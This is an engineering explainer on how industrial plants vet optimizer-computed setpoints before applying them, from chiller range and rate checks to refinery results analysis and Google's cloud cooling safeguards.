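# On-site checks of remotely computed setpoints in industrial plants

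## What a local check does and where it sits

A setpoint is the target value for a controller, such as a water temperature of 45°F, a tank level or a flow rate through a pipe. A large plant has hundreds or thousands of them. For most of the history of automatic control, operators entered setpoints by hand, or rules on the plant's own computers produced them. Some now come from an optimizer, software that runs outside the control system, often in a distant data centre, and computes setpoints to save energy or raise profit. The control system consists of the on-site computers that read the sensors and drive the valves, pumps and motors, and it does not have to accept the optimizer's setpoints. A local check is any test that the site runs on a setpoint it has received before using it. The check can be as simple as confirming that the setpoint lies between a minimum and a maximum.

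### The path from optimizer to valve

Automatic control works in loops. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on industrial computers, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a command, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the command. Loops can nest, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint of an inner one. An optimizer is in effect the outermost loop, slower and farther away than the others.

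In the cooling plant of a large building, a refrigeration machine called a chiller cools water, which pumps send round the building to cool the air. The chiller moves the heat into a second circuit, the condenser water, which carries it to a cooling tower outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimizer that sent setpoints to two plants of this general type, including a temperature for the water leaving each chiller and another for the cooling tower.

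*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how remotely computed setpoints reach the equipment at Google's data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads a snapshot of the sensors, chooses new settings and sends them to the site, where the local control system verifies them before use. Suppose the software sends a chilled-water setpoint of 46°F to replace the current 45°F. A supervisory computer on the site receives the new value, and the local checks run either there or one level down, in the chiller's controller. If the value passes, the computer writes it over the old one in the controller. The outgoing water is now a degree colder than the setpoint, so the controller moves a valve in the compressor to pump less refrigerant.

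The optimizer changes only the setpoint, which the controller compares with its thermometer reading. The controller operates the valve, so the chiller keeps running if the network fails. But the controller will drive the plant to a bad setpoint just as it would to a good one.

Engineers can choose where on this route to put the check, and the advice favours a place close to the equipment. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* reproduces a rule that calls for a check inside the programmable logic controller (PLC), the small rugged computer that runs an individual machine. Operator screens usually refuse absurd entries, but the rule adds this second test because an intruder can send values to the PLC without going through the screen. *Secure programming techniques for PLC*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, makes the same recommendation. The rule comes from a list of twenty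 that *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now* introduced to PLC programmers. The list was based on what PLCs can do rather than adapted from rules for office software.

To receive remotely computed setpoints, a plant also has to open some inbound path into its network, and the local check sits at the end of that path. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, favors designs in which data flows out of the plant network and no outside system has standing access to it. A cloud optimizer that writes setpoints every five minutes fits poorly with that preference.

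### Safety shutdown systems

Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which can look like a local check. According to NIST, this system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It acts on the plant's measured condition, regardless of whether an operator, an optimizer or an intruder chose the setpoint.

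HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip responds to an excursion that has already begun. An interlock, which resembles a local check, blocks a control action that might start one. But HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, whereas a local check is usually a few lines of code inside it. HSE does not allow anyone to claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. In a risk assessment, it counts such failures among the causes of an accident and gives no credit for the control system as a defence. By that reasoning, a local check gets no credit either. HSE still asks that control systems "prevent or verify operator commands" that could force the protective layer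 to act, and a local check does this for commands from an optimizer.

The two layers also catch different problems. A bad setpoint is one that would break an operating limit, damage equipment or make the plant run worse if applied. Such a setpoint can waste electricity for a month without bringing any measurement near a trip threshold. Trips also often stop production, so relying on them to catch the optimizer's errors would cause outages.

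### The checks and their formulas

Write *a* for the requested setpoint. A range check tests

min ≤ *a* ≤ max

and needs no knowledge of the plant beyond the two limits. Someone has to choose those limits, and they differ from building to building. ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021), from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives 60°F as a typical maximum for chilled water. It advises a lower figure where the chillers do not accept so high a setting or where water at 60°F could never cool some of the rooms enough. One of the plants that Luo and colleagues describe had a range of 40 to 52°F. A request for 55°F would pass under ASHRAE's typical value and fail there.

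A rate limit caps the speed of change:

|*a*_new − *a*_old| ≤ *r* · Δ*t*

Here *r* is the fastest permitted change per minute and Δ*t* is the number of minutes allowed for the move. The old value must be the setpoint in force. If the program stores the last *requested* value instead, an excessive request will pass when the optimizer repeats it, because the difference is then zero. Δ*t* also needs a maximum. Otherwise, after an hour without network communication, a limit of 0.2°F per minute would permit a jump of 12°F, the full width of the range from 40 to 52°F.

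The age check compares clocks:

*t*_now − *t*_sent ≤ *T*_max

An age check requires a message that carries the time of sending. The International Electrotechnical Commission's telecontrol standard (IEC, 2000) includes a setpoint command with such a time tag. If messages stop altogether, the check has no message to test, so engineers add a "heartbeat". ABB explains that this signal shows the control system that an external optimizing controller is still running. Watchdog timers raise an alarm when the heartbeat stops. Emerson, which sells optimizing software that runs inside the control system, lists the need for these timers among the burdens of software layered above the control system.

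Neither device detects a recently sent setpoint that was computed from old measurements. This could realistically happen. Control Global's *Advances in model predictive control* describes optimizing controllers that substitute a simulated measurement when a real one is missing, up to a time limit set by the user. A thorough age check would therefore test both when the setpoint was sent and when the oldest measurement used to compute it was taken.

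A state check asks whether the setpoint suits the plant's present condition. In general form it is

*g*(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0

where *s* stands for the current sensor readings and *g* for whatever rule the engineers have written. An invented example: while indoor humidity exceeds 60%, the chilled-water setpoint may not exceed 46°F, because warmer water removes too little moisture from the air. State checks can catch far more than fixed limits can. They also depend on working sensors, and on somebody having thought of the rule.

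Operator confirmation replaces the formula with a person. The control system applies *a* only if an operator approves it within a set time. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop. An optimizer that sends a value every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day for each setpoint. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one in a hundred at best. Those figures are for responses to demands such as alarms. Approving a stream of mostly sensible recommendations is a different task, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much a confirmation step would help.

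### A request for 50°F

This example uses fictitious numbers, though the permitted range matches the one just quoted. A chiller's setpoint is 45°F. The permitted range is 40 to 52°F and the rate limit is 1°F per five minutes, so *r* = 0.2°F per minute. The optimizer requests 50°F and repeats the request every five minutes.

The range check passes, since 40 ≤ 50 ≤ 52. The rate check fails, since |50 − 45| = 5 and the limit allows 0.2 × 5 = 1. What happens next depends on the response the engineers have programmed.

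| Response to the failed check | Setpoint at once | Setpoint after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject and hold the last value | 45°F | 45°F |
| Clamp | 46°F | 50°F |
| Hand over to a fallback controller whose rule gives 44°F | 44°F | 44°F |

When a local check rejects a setpoint, the plant still needs one to run on. Holding the last accepted value is the least disruptive choice, and over a few minutes the plant loses little more than the saving the new setpoint would have brought. Holding it for a day can cause problems, because a setpoint that suited a cool evening may not suit a hot afternoon but would still pass a range check.

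Some designs replace an invalid value with a fixed default. An example in the PLC rule on Instrumentation Tools resets any valve-pressure entry outside the range 0 to 100 to zero, a presumably safe value. Used unchanged for a chiller, the same code would set the water temperature target to 0°F, which is 32 degrees below freezing. The rule also allows using the last correct value instead, with a log entry for later analysis.

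Clamping replaces a setpoint that fails the check with the nearest permitted value, here 46°F. This keeps most of the benefit of a good request but only delays a bad one. The setpoint still rises through 47, 48 and 49°F, reaching 50°F twenty minutes after the first message. The delay is useful if someone is monitoring the plant and an alarm alerts them. Clamping without an alarm also hides faults. If an optimizer requested 500°F by mistake, the setpoint would eventually settle at 52°F, which looks normal. An optimizer that learns from its own results also needs to receive the value the plant applied, or it will attribute the results of running at 46°F to a setpoint of 50°F.

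The fallback controller is the set of on-site rules that runs the plant without the optimizer. Building control systems often already support this kind of fallback. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* describes how BACnet, a common protocol for building equipment, keeps sixteen slots for competing commands to one device, with slot 1 reserved for manual life-safety commands. The value in the highest-priority occupied slot takes effect, and if all the slots are empty, a stored default applies. An engineer can give the optimizer a higher-priority slot than the fallback rules. When the check fails, the control system empties that slot and the value from the rules takes effect. The plant then loses the optimizer's savings, and the change in setpoint may jolt the equipment. Frequent handovers could wear the equipment more than the bad setpoint would have.

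### Two acceptable setpoints that do harm together

A range check tests one number at a time, but a chiller needs a minimum difference in refrigerant pressure between its condenser, where it gives up heat, and its evaporator, where it takes heat from the chilled water. Water temperatures stand in for the pressures. For two of its chiller models, Trane's *Condenser Water Control for RTHD and RTWD* requires the water leaving the condenser to be 17°F warmer than the water leaving the evaporator within two minutes of start-up, and 25°F warmer from then on.

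In this example, again with invented temperatures, the condenser water warms by 10°F on its way through the machine. The plant is running with chilled water at 45°F and tower water at 65°F, so the condenser water leaves at 75°F and the gap between it and the chilled water is 30°F. The optimizer then sends two changes, raising the chilled water to 50°F and lowering the tower water to 60°F. Either change alone would reduce the gap to 25°F, which is just enough. Together they would reduce it to 70 − 50 = 20°F, which is below the minimum. Yet both values are within the ranges that Luo and colleagues list, 40 to 52°F for the chiller and 40 to 100°F for the tower.

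According to a chiller manual on ManualsOnline, a chiller's own protection may switch it off before the pressure difference has built up enough. This can happen when a building needs cooling on a sunny Monday but the tower water is at 40°F after a cool autumn weekend.

Optimizers are likely to bring the two setpoints too close together, because doing so saves energy. Colder condenser water lowers a chiller's power consumption, as Trane's *Condenser Water Temperature Control* notes, and warmer chilled water also reduces the compressor's work. The remedy is a state check on the pair, which requires (*c* + 10) − *a* ≥ 25, or *c* ≥ *a* + 15, where *c* is the tower setpoint and *a* is the chilled-water setpoint.

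Clamping can cause the same problem even when the request is sound. From the same starting point, suppose the optimizer requests 42°F chilled water and 70°F tower water, a gap of 28°F. If a rate limit holds the tower water to 66°F while the chilled-water setpoint, subject only to a range check, passes unchanged, the gap falls to 24°F, a combination nobody chose. When setpoints depend on each other, it is safer to accept or refuse them as a set.

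### Where bad setpoints come from

Faulty sensors are the most ordinary source of bad setpoints. Luo and colleagues found sensors that stuck at one reading, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible values. From such readings, an optimizer can compute a setpoint that looks normal but is wrong for the plant's actual state. A state check can catch the error if it uses a different sensor, but a check that relies on the same faulty thermometer will pass the setpoint. Wypior, writing on another of the twenty PLC rules, recommends plausibility checks on the measurements themselves to keep corrupted readings out of the calculation.

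A wrong model is harder to detect. Scale and dirt reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, but cleaning restores it at once, so a model fitted to the dirty chiller is then out of date. Its setpoints still arrive on time, within range and without sudden jumps. A state check detects the error only if the error violates a condition that someone has specified. An up-to-date simulation of the plant might do better, and so might an operator who knows the machine.

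Software and unit errors often produce extreme values, which a range check is good at catching. A chilled-water setpoint of 45°F is 7.2 in Celsius, and a controller that expects Fahrenheit will reject 7.2 because it is below the minimum of 40. But the check catches a unit error only if the wrong number happens to fall outside the limits. In one of the plants, condenser-water flow could range from 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute. A request for 1,000 gallons per minute sent by mistake in litres would read 3,785, which is nearly four times the intended flow but still within the limits. A rate limit would probably stop that request.

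Stale data comes from slow networks, stalled programs and queues of messages that arrive all at once after an interruption. CISA lists delay among the risks of connecting industrial control to the cloud. The age check is meant to catch stale data. The other checks mostly let it through, since an hour-old setpoint was usually reasonable an hour ago.

Unlike other causes of bad setpoints, an intruder can adapt. A range check stops crude sabotage, and an age check stops the replay of a recorded message unless the intruder can also forge its time tag. But an intruder who has learned the limits can choose the worst permitted values and change them at the fastest permitted rate. A state check lets fewer of these values through, and an operator may notice the pattern and object. An intruder who can reprogram the controller can delete the check, leaving only the protection on separate equipment.

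### Misses and false rejections

A local check can err by letting a bad setpoint through, which is a miss, or by blocking a good one, which is a false rejection. The miss rate is the share of arriving bad setpoints that the check lets through, and the false-rejection rate is the share of arriving good setpoints that it blocks. Tighter limits generally lower the miss rate and raise the false-rejection rate. CISA advises operators to know both kinds of error for an AI system and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, since even a low false-rejection rate can make false rejections far outnumber correct ones when bad setpoints are rare.

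Whether the 50°F request should be accepted depends on the weather. On a dry, mild day it may be a good setpoint, in which case a check that blocks it because of its rate of change makes a false rejection. On a humid day it leaves the building damp, but a site with only a range check would accept it, which is a miss.

Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the supply water had an upper limit of 45°F. The thermometer inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so with the chiller's setpoint at 45°F, the main sensor measured 43°F. The optimizer learned to request 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. A range check that applied the 45°F water limit to the chiller's setpoint would have rejected this request, even though the water met the limit at the main sensor. The 47°F setpoint was correct only if the main sensor was the accurate one.

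Neither rate is easy to measure in a working plant. A rejected setpoint never takes effect, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm, and a miss that just wastes energy may show up only as a slightly higher bill. A log of rejections gives a count, but measuring an error rate requires testing the check on setpoints already known to be good or bad.

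## Refinery optimizers: deciding whether a computed setpoint should be applied

Refineries and chemical plants were using optimizers long before cloud software adjusted chillers. In what engineers call real-time optimization, a computer repeatedly takes current measurements and prices, calculates the most profitable conditions within the plant's limits, and sends them to the controllers as setpoints.

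A refinery optimizer usually runs on a computer at the site. *Real-Time Optimization*, a textbook chapter, places the calculation in the plant's own computer control system. The plant still needs a rule for deciding whether a new setpoint should replace the current one, just as it would if the setpoint came from a distant data centre. Researchers on these optimizers have developed such a rule for one question, whether a proposed change reflects a real change in the plant or only sensor noise.

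### One cycle of an optimizer

*Real-time optimization boosts capacity of Korean olefins plant* (Yoon, Dasgupta and Mijares, 1996) describes an ethylene plant at Daesan, South Korea, that makes raw materials for plastics from naphtha, a light oil fraction. The plant's optimizer was running automatically by November 1994 and completed a cycle about every four hours.

1. The program waits for steady operation. Its model describes a plant at rest, so readings taken during a change would distort the fit. A tank that is filling, for example, looks like a tank that leaks. The program tests about 30 measurements and continues only if all of them are steady enough.
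2. It screens the measurements. It averages about 300 readings, removes spikes and runs more than 50 consistency checks. One of these looks for heat exchangers in which the cold stream appears to be hotter than the hot one.
3. It fits the model, which has 64,000 equations. This means adjusting quantities that no sensor measures, such as the efficiency of a compressor, until the model reproduces the readings.
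4. It optimizes. About 30 quantities are free to vary, and the program searches for the combination with the highest profit, roughly the value of the products minus the cost of feedstock and energy.
5. The site examines the result. Engineers have set a maximum step for each setpoint, and the new values appear on the operators' screens 15 minutes before they take effect.
6. Unless an operator rejects them, the values go to the controllers.

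The maximum steps are a form of rate limit. *Review of Real Time Optimization in the Chemical Process Industries* (Naysmith and Douglas, 1995) reports a rule of thumb that they should allow no more change than the plant can make in one to three hours. The plant has to settle before the next cycle can begin.

The 15-minute window is a weaker check than operator confirmation, because the setpoints take effect if nobody objects. But with only six decisions a day, an operator has time to think about each one. Yoon and colleagues credit the optimizer and a new control layer beneath it with raising profits by almost 12%. They do not say how often operators rejected a setpoint, or whether those rejections were correct.

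### How noise reaches the setpoint

At Daesan the fifth step relied on fixed limits and on people. A statistical test can do part of that work. Miletic and Marlin (1996) warned in *Results analysis for real-time optimization (RTO)* that an optimizer might change the plant too often in response to measurement noise. In *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, Miletic and Marlin (1998) set out a test, which they call results analysis, for distinguishing noise from real change.

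Noise gets into a setpoint in two stages. An error in the measurements shifts the fitted parameters of the model, and the shifted parameters then move the optimum. Write *z* for the measurements, *β* for the parameters and *x* for the setpoints. For small errors, each stage is a multiplication by a matrix of sensitivities, so the two combine into one:

*S* = (d*x*/d*β*) · (d*β*/d*z*)

Let *U* be the covariance matrix of the measurement noise. It lists how much each reading scatters and how far the errors of different readings go together, and engineers can estimate it from recent plant data. The covariance matrix of the computed setpoints is then

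*Q* = *S* *U* *S*ᵀ

Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, give the test that follows. It compares the proposed change with *Q* through a single number, Hotelling's *T*²:

*T*² = (*x*_new − *x*_old)ᵀ *Q*⁻¹ (*x*_new − *x*_old)

The plant adopts the new setpoints only if *T*² exceeds the limit

*m*(*N* + 1)(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − *m*)) · *F*

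where *m* is the number of setpoints, *N* is the number of readings behind the estimate of *U*, and *F* comes from a standard statistical table for *m* and *N* − *m* degrees of freedom at the chosen confidence level. Dividing by *Q* does more than scale each change by its own noise. If noise usually pushes two setpoints up together, a proposal to raise both is unremarkable, while a proposal to raise one and lower the other by the same amounts gets a much higher *T*².

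Unlike a rate limit, results analysis stops small changes and lets large ones through.

### A reactor at 85°C

Here is an invented case with one setpoint. A reactor runs at 85°C, and an analyzer measures the percentage of product in the outflow. The analyzer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. When the reading rises by one point, the fitting step infers that the catalyst is 2% more active. For each extra 1% of activity, the optimizer lowers the best temperature by 1°C. So *S* = −1 × 2 = −2°C per point, and

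*Q* = (−2)² × 0.5² = 1

Noise alone therefore gives the computed setpoint a standard deviation of 1°C. With 50 readings and 99% confidence, *F* is about 7.18 and the limit is 1.02 × 7.18, or about 7.3. For a single setpoint, *T*² is the squared change divided by *Q*, so a change has to exceed √7.3 ≈ 2.7°C.

If the optimizer computes a setpoint of 83°C, *T*² is 4 and the reactor stays at 85°C. If it computes 81°C, *T*² is 16 and the setpoint changes. The test also blocks a change to 83°C when 83°C really is the better temperature, which is a false rejection. This usually loses little profit, because profit changes slowly near its maximum.

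A site that receives setpoints from a remote optimizer could run the same test, but it would need either *Q* along with the setpoint or a model to compute *Q*. If the optimizer supplies *Q*, a fault that understates the noise will lead the site to accept more of the optimizer's changes.

### Results in simulated reactors

Miletic and Marlin tried the method on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated chemical process that researchers have used as a test case since 1960. Profit rose although the plant made fewer changes. The test rejected most changes caused by noise and let through most meaningful ones.

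Cheng and Zafiriou give figures for a different simulated reactor. Their optimizer corrects the direction of each move directly from the measurements, without refitting its model, so *S* has only one stage. It set a feed rate and the reactor temperature, using reaction rates that differed from the true ones. Cheng and Zafiriou added noise of 1.2% to the measured concentrations and took 50 readings in each period of steady operation. The limit on *T*² was 10.53.

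Without the test, the setpoints approached the optimum over the first 22 periods and then kept fluctuating around it. The test allowed the useful early changes and then kept the setpoints steady. Its one mistake was blocking a change that was still needed in period 14, but the optimizer recovered afterwards. The fluctuations had done little harm in this reactor, so most of the benefit was steadier operation. Cheng and Zafiriou could identify the mistake only because they had built the simulation and knew the true optimum.

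### When the best setpoint lies on a limit

The most profitable conditions often lie at a limit, such as the highest temperature the equipment can stand, and the formula for *Q* fails there. Suppose the reactor in the example may not exceed 90°C and the optimizer would otherwise set it to 91°C. Small errors in the reading leave the computed setpoint at exactly 90°C, so its calculated noise is zero. If a larger error then lowers the setpoint to 89°C, the formula treats the change as infinitely significant because it compares it with zero noise.

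Zhang and colleagues (2001), in *Results analysis for trust constrained real-time optimization*, warned that limiting how far a setpoint can move per cycle can seriously degrade the existing tests. In the example, if the optimizer may move the temperature by at most 2°C per cycle but the test requires a change of more than 2.7°C, no change ever passes, even when the best temperature is 10°C away. They proposed an additional test on the optimization's dual variables, which measure how strongly each limit constrains the solution.

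Yip and Marlin (2003), in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System*, use a different method to compare the old and new optima. For each one, they first ignore the limits and compute the region in which the optimum probably lies, given the noise. They then move every point in that region that breaks a limit to the permitted point that loses the least profit. Finally, they find the confidence level at which the two resulting regions just touch. If that level is high, the optima are far apart compared with the noise, and the plant adopts the new setpoint.

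The engineer chooses the threshold, and a poor choice can make the test worse than no test. In a simulation of 100 optimizer runs on the Williams-Otto reactor, with a sudden change in one reaction rate halfway through, total profit was $106,570 without the test. A threshold of 50% raised profit by about 0.1%, to $106,670. A threshold of 70% lowered it by about 0.2%, to $106,370, because the optimizer no longer followed the change closely enough. The model in Yip and Marlin's optimizer had the right equations, and only its parameters were uncertain.

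### Steady errors pass the test

Yip and Marlin divide an optimizer's errors into variability, which is scatter caused by noise, and offset, which is the gap between the true optimum and the one the model would predict without noise. A biased sensor or a wrong model produces offset. Results analysis deals with variability.

Suppose the analyzer in the 85°C example develops a fault and reads three points too low. The fitting step estimates that the catalyst has lost 6% of its activity, and the optimizer computes a new setpoint of 91°C. *T*² is 36, nearly five times the limit, so the plant adopts the bad setpoint. In the next cycle, the analyzer still reads three points low and the optimizer again computes a setpoint of about 91°C. The proposed change is now close to zero, so the test does not reveal the fault.

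Slow drift has the same result. If the reading falls by 0.1 points a week, the requested temperature rises by 0.2°C a week, and the gap passes 2.7°C within about three months. A stuck sensor can make matters worse because its readings do not vary, so a program that estimates *U* from recent data underestimates the noise, which raises *T*².

A wrong model can reduce profit even when every sensor is perfect. In the lecture slides *Steady-state Real-Time Optimization*, Pannocchia applies the optimum of a mismatched model to the Williams-Otto reactor and gets a profit of 151.3, against 193.2 at the true optimum, a loss of 22%. The optimizer would give the same answer every time, which counts in its favor in a test for noise. Zyngier (2006) points out in *Monitoring, Diagnosing and Enhancing the Performance of Linear Closed-Loop Real-Time Optimization Systems* that feedback from fresh measurements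 can reduce the effects of a mismatched model but in general cannot remove them.

One kind of bad fit can be detected. It occurs when the data can barely distinguish two parameters, for instance because a dirty heat exchanger and a weak pump would have almost the same effect on the readings. A little noise then causes large errors in the estimates of both. Miletic and Marlin (1998), in *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, added a test that detects this condition and keeps the estimates from reaching the optimizer.

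### Checking measurements against each other

The program usually guards against a biased sensor earlier in the cycle, when it screens the measurements. Naysmith and Douglas distinguish random errors, which average to zero, from gross errors, which come from biased or broken instruments, leaks and inaccurate models. Gross errors are detected by checking for readings that conflict with conservation of mass or energy.

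In another example with invented numbers, a pipe splits in two, and the meters show 100 tonnes per hour going in and 60 and 44 coming out. The measured outflow exceeds the inflow by 4 tonnes per hour. If each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hour, the noise of the balance has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, and chance alone would produce an imbalance above 3.4 only one time in twenty. The measured imbalance is above that threshold, so the program raises an alarm.

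The alarm matters because the program's next step is data reconciliation, which adjusts all the readings by the smallest amounts that make the balance close. Here that gives 101.3, 58.7 and 42.7. This works well for random errors, but if the true flows are 100, 60 and 40 and only the third meter is wrong, it makes two good readings worse and corrects only a third of the error in the bad one. The program therefore needs to find the faulty meter and drop it before reconciling. To identify the meter, it needs a second balance, for example around the equipment that the third meter feeds.

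With single readings and the alarm set at 3.4, such a test misses a bias of 2 tonnes per hour in one meter about 79% of the time, a bias of 4 about 36% and a bias of 6 about 7%. Averaging 50 independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of seven, which makes even the bias of 2 easy to detect. But averaging does not remove the effect of small leaks, so a very sensitive test will also raise alarms about meters that work perfectly.

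Gross-error detection only partly answers the objection to results analysis. It needs more measurements than the balances require. If the analyzer is the only instrument that bears on the catalyst's activity, no other reading can be used to check it, and the fitting step puts its whole error into the activity estimate. If meters at both ends of a pipe read high by the same amount, their readings match and the error can go undetected. A model with the wrong reaction rates can also satisfy every mass balance.

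When readings conflicted at Daesan, the program automatically changed how it treated the suspect variable. It cancelled a run if key data were missing or could not be reconciled. Engineers kept revising the 50-odd checks as the plant's operation changed. Yoon and colleagues do not report how many faults these checks caught or missed. A year earlier, Naysmith and Douglas had found very little published work comparing detection methods.

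### Two Brazilian refineries

Evidence from working plants is scarce and rather discouraging. Mendoza, Graciano and colleagues, in *Assessing the Reliability of Different Real-Time Optimization Methodologies*, found no consensus on whether real-time optimization raises profits. Krishnamoorthy (2019) writes in a doctoral thesis that plants use it less than one would expect.

Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016) published the most detailed study, *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*. They studied two commercial optimizers on crude oil distillation units at two Brazilian refineries and took most of their data from one of them.

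Its test for steady operation used the ratio

*R* = *s*_d² / *s*²

where *s*² is the variance of a signal over a stretch of time and *s*_d² is the average squared difference between one reading and the next. For pure noise *R* is about 2. When a signal drifts, *s*² grows while the differences between neighbouring readings stay small, so *R* falls. The software counted a signal as steady when *R* was above a critical value. It also let the user set a minimum for *s*_d², and a high minimum makes almost any signal pass.

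Câmara and colleagues compared the two versions on eight signals over 23 days. Depending on the signal, the original test found it steady 0 to 6.8% of the time, and the refinery's adjusted version found it steady 81.1 to 99.5% of the time. Neither version was satisfactory. The original rejected a flow that looked steady for 200 minutes, because successive readings were too similar to each other to count as pure noise. The adjusted version accepted readings taken while the plant was changing, which then went into a model that assumes the plant is steady.

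Later steps also had problems. The optimizer ran 1,000 times in three months, and the fitting step reached a solution in only 59.7% of the runs. Eleven of the fitted parameters described the crude oil. The refinery switched crude about once a week, yet many of these parameters often changed by as much as 20% between estimates about an hour and a half apart. The software kept each parameter within fixed bounds, and one of them was at a bound in 92.1% of the successful runs. As with a clamped setpoint, the bounds made the values look reasonable. Câmara and colleagues argue that the bounds also pushed the error into other estimates.

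The median predicted gain in profit was 0.01% per run. Predicted gains are always positive because the optimizer reports the best improvement it finds, so Câmara and colleagues compared each prediction with the profit that the model calculated at the start of the next run. The median difference was negative, so profit fell short of the prediction in more than half of the cases. The predicted gains are so small that a slight shortfall is enough to cancel them. Both figures come from the optimizer's own model, so neither measures what the refinery earned. Zyngier explains that this can't be measured exactly because sensors are inaccurate or missing.

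Câmara and colleagues concluded that the results needed a statistical significance test, and cited Miletic and Marlin's test among others. Quelhas's doctoral thesis, *A Theoretical and Practical Analysis of Real Time Optimization (RTO) Implementations* (2013), had gone further by advising engineers to weigh such weaknesses before dismissing simpler methods, such as off-line optimization.

### Polymer plants in 2023 and 2025

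More recent installations rely on caution and layers of control. *Real-Time Optimization for a Multi-Reactor Polymerization Process*, by Kaufmann, Seeböck and colleagues, describes optimizers that the plastics maker Borealis, now part of Borouge International, installed in a polypropylene plant in 2023 and a polyethylene plant in 2025. The company planned a third for 2026.

The software runs on the same server as the controllers that receive its setpoints. It may calculate new values every one to five minutes, but it applies them only when temperatures, production rates and product composition are close to steady. During a disturbance or a switch to another grade of plastic, it keeps calculating setpoints but does not apply them. Operators can turn it off at any time. At the first plant, it ran in advisory mode for several weeks while engineers compared its proposed setpoints with their own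 judgement, before they allowed it to apply them.

Accepted setpoints go to a layer of predictive controllers, which work out how to move the reactors to the new conditions without breaking a limit on the way. Kaufmann and colleagues report no violation of quality or safety limits during commissioning, and credit this layered design. The polyethylene plant used significantly less catalyst for the same output, though the company keeps the figure confidential. The researchers mention no statistical test like Miletic and Marlin's and no count of proposals that the engineers turned down, so the checks may have stopped bad setpoints, or few may have arrived.

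Operators at the polyethylene plant have since moved their usual targets closer to the optimizer's, and the plant now runs closer to its economic optimum even when the optimizer is off. The change may also make a bad setpoint harder to spot, because the operators' idea of a normal value now comes partly from the software they supervise.

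## Google's data-centre cooling: constraints checked in the cloud and again on site

Borealis runs its optimizers on the same server as the controllers they guide. Google's cooling optimizer runs in the cloud, and Google checks each setpoint before it leaves the cloud and again when it reaches the site.

### Recommendations that operators carried out

The first version of the system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built it by training neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on temperatures, pump speeds, setpoints and other records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. At a PUE of 1.10, cooling, electrical losses and other overheads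 add 10% to what the computers consume.

A setpoint can lower PUE and still be unsafe, since even turning off the cooling would lower PUE for a while. Two more groups of networks therefore predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the system used them to simulate its recommendations and keep them within operating limits. This was a kind of state check, but it ran inside the optimizer and relied on the same type of network as the PUE predictions. Conditions that were rare in the sensor records could have caused errors in all the networks' predictions.

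In a test at a working data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the total overhead by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead.

Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But this took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without the manual work. According to the technology news site 9to5Google, they wanted finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. So the manual step, meant to stop the optimizer's errors, could also add errors.

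In written answers for Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Gao said the system had suggested reducing a flow of water that carries heat away, where engineers would normally increase it. An operator who judged by habit might have refused, which would have been a false rejection if the advice was good. Google has not reported how many recommendations its operators rejected, so control-room experiments provide better evidence on human approval.

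### One five-minute cycle

By 2018 the system was applying its setpoints directly, under the operators' supervision. In each cycle, neural networks in the cloud use the latest sensor readings to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible combinations. Even six setpoints with 40 possible values each would give about four billion.

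The system also estimates its confidence that each candidate action is good and discards those with low confidence. This matters because a search through billions of predictions for the lowest energy use tends to select predictions that are mistakenly low. Such errors are most likely where the networks have seen little data.

The system then chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy safety constraints defined by the data centre's operators. The site then tests the chosen setpoints against its own constraints. Google has not explained how the site responds when a setpoint fails this test.

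### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. Some act on a setpoint before the plant uses it, and others limit the damage afterwards.

| Mechanism | When it acts |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Before use, in the cloud |
| Two-layer verification | Before use, in the cloud and then on site |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | Throughout |
| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | After use |
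| Automatic failover to a neutral state | After a constraint is broken |
| Smooth transfer | During a failover |
| On-site rules as a backup | After the plant leaves AI control |
| Human override | At any time |

Only the on-site layer of the two-layer verification is a local check in the sense used so far. Monitoring can reveal a bad setpoint that passed both layers, but only after the plant has begun to respond to it. Smooth transfer reduces the disturbance when the fallback controller takes over. The human override takes precedence over any action by the AI, but someone first has to notice that something is wrong.

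Two of the entries are vague. Constant communication may include a heartbeat signal, but Google does not say how long the site waits for the cloud. It also does not define the "neutral state", so it is unclear whether this is the same as control by the on-site rules.

### Savings within a narrow operating range

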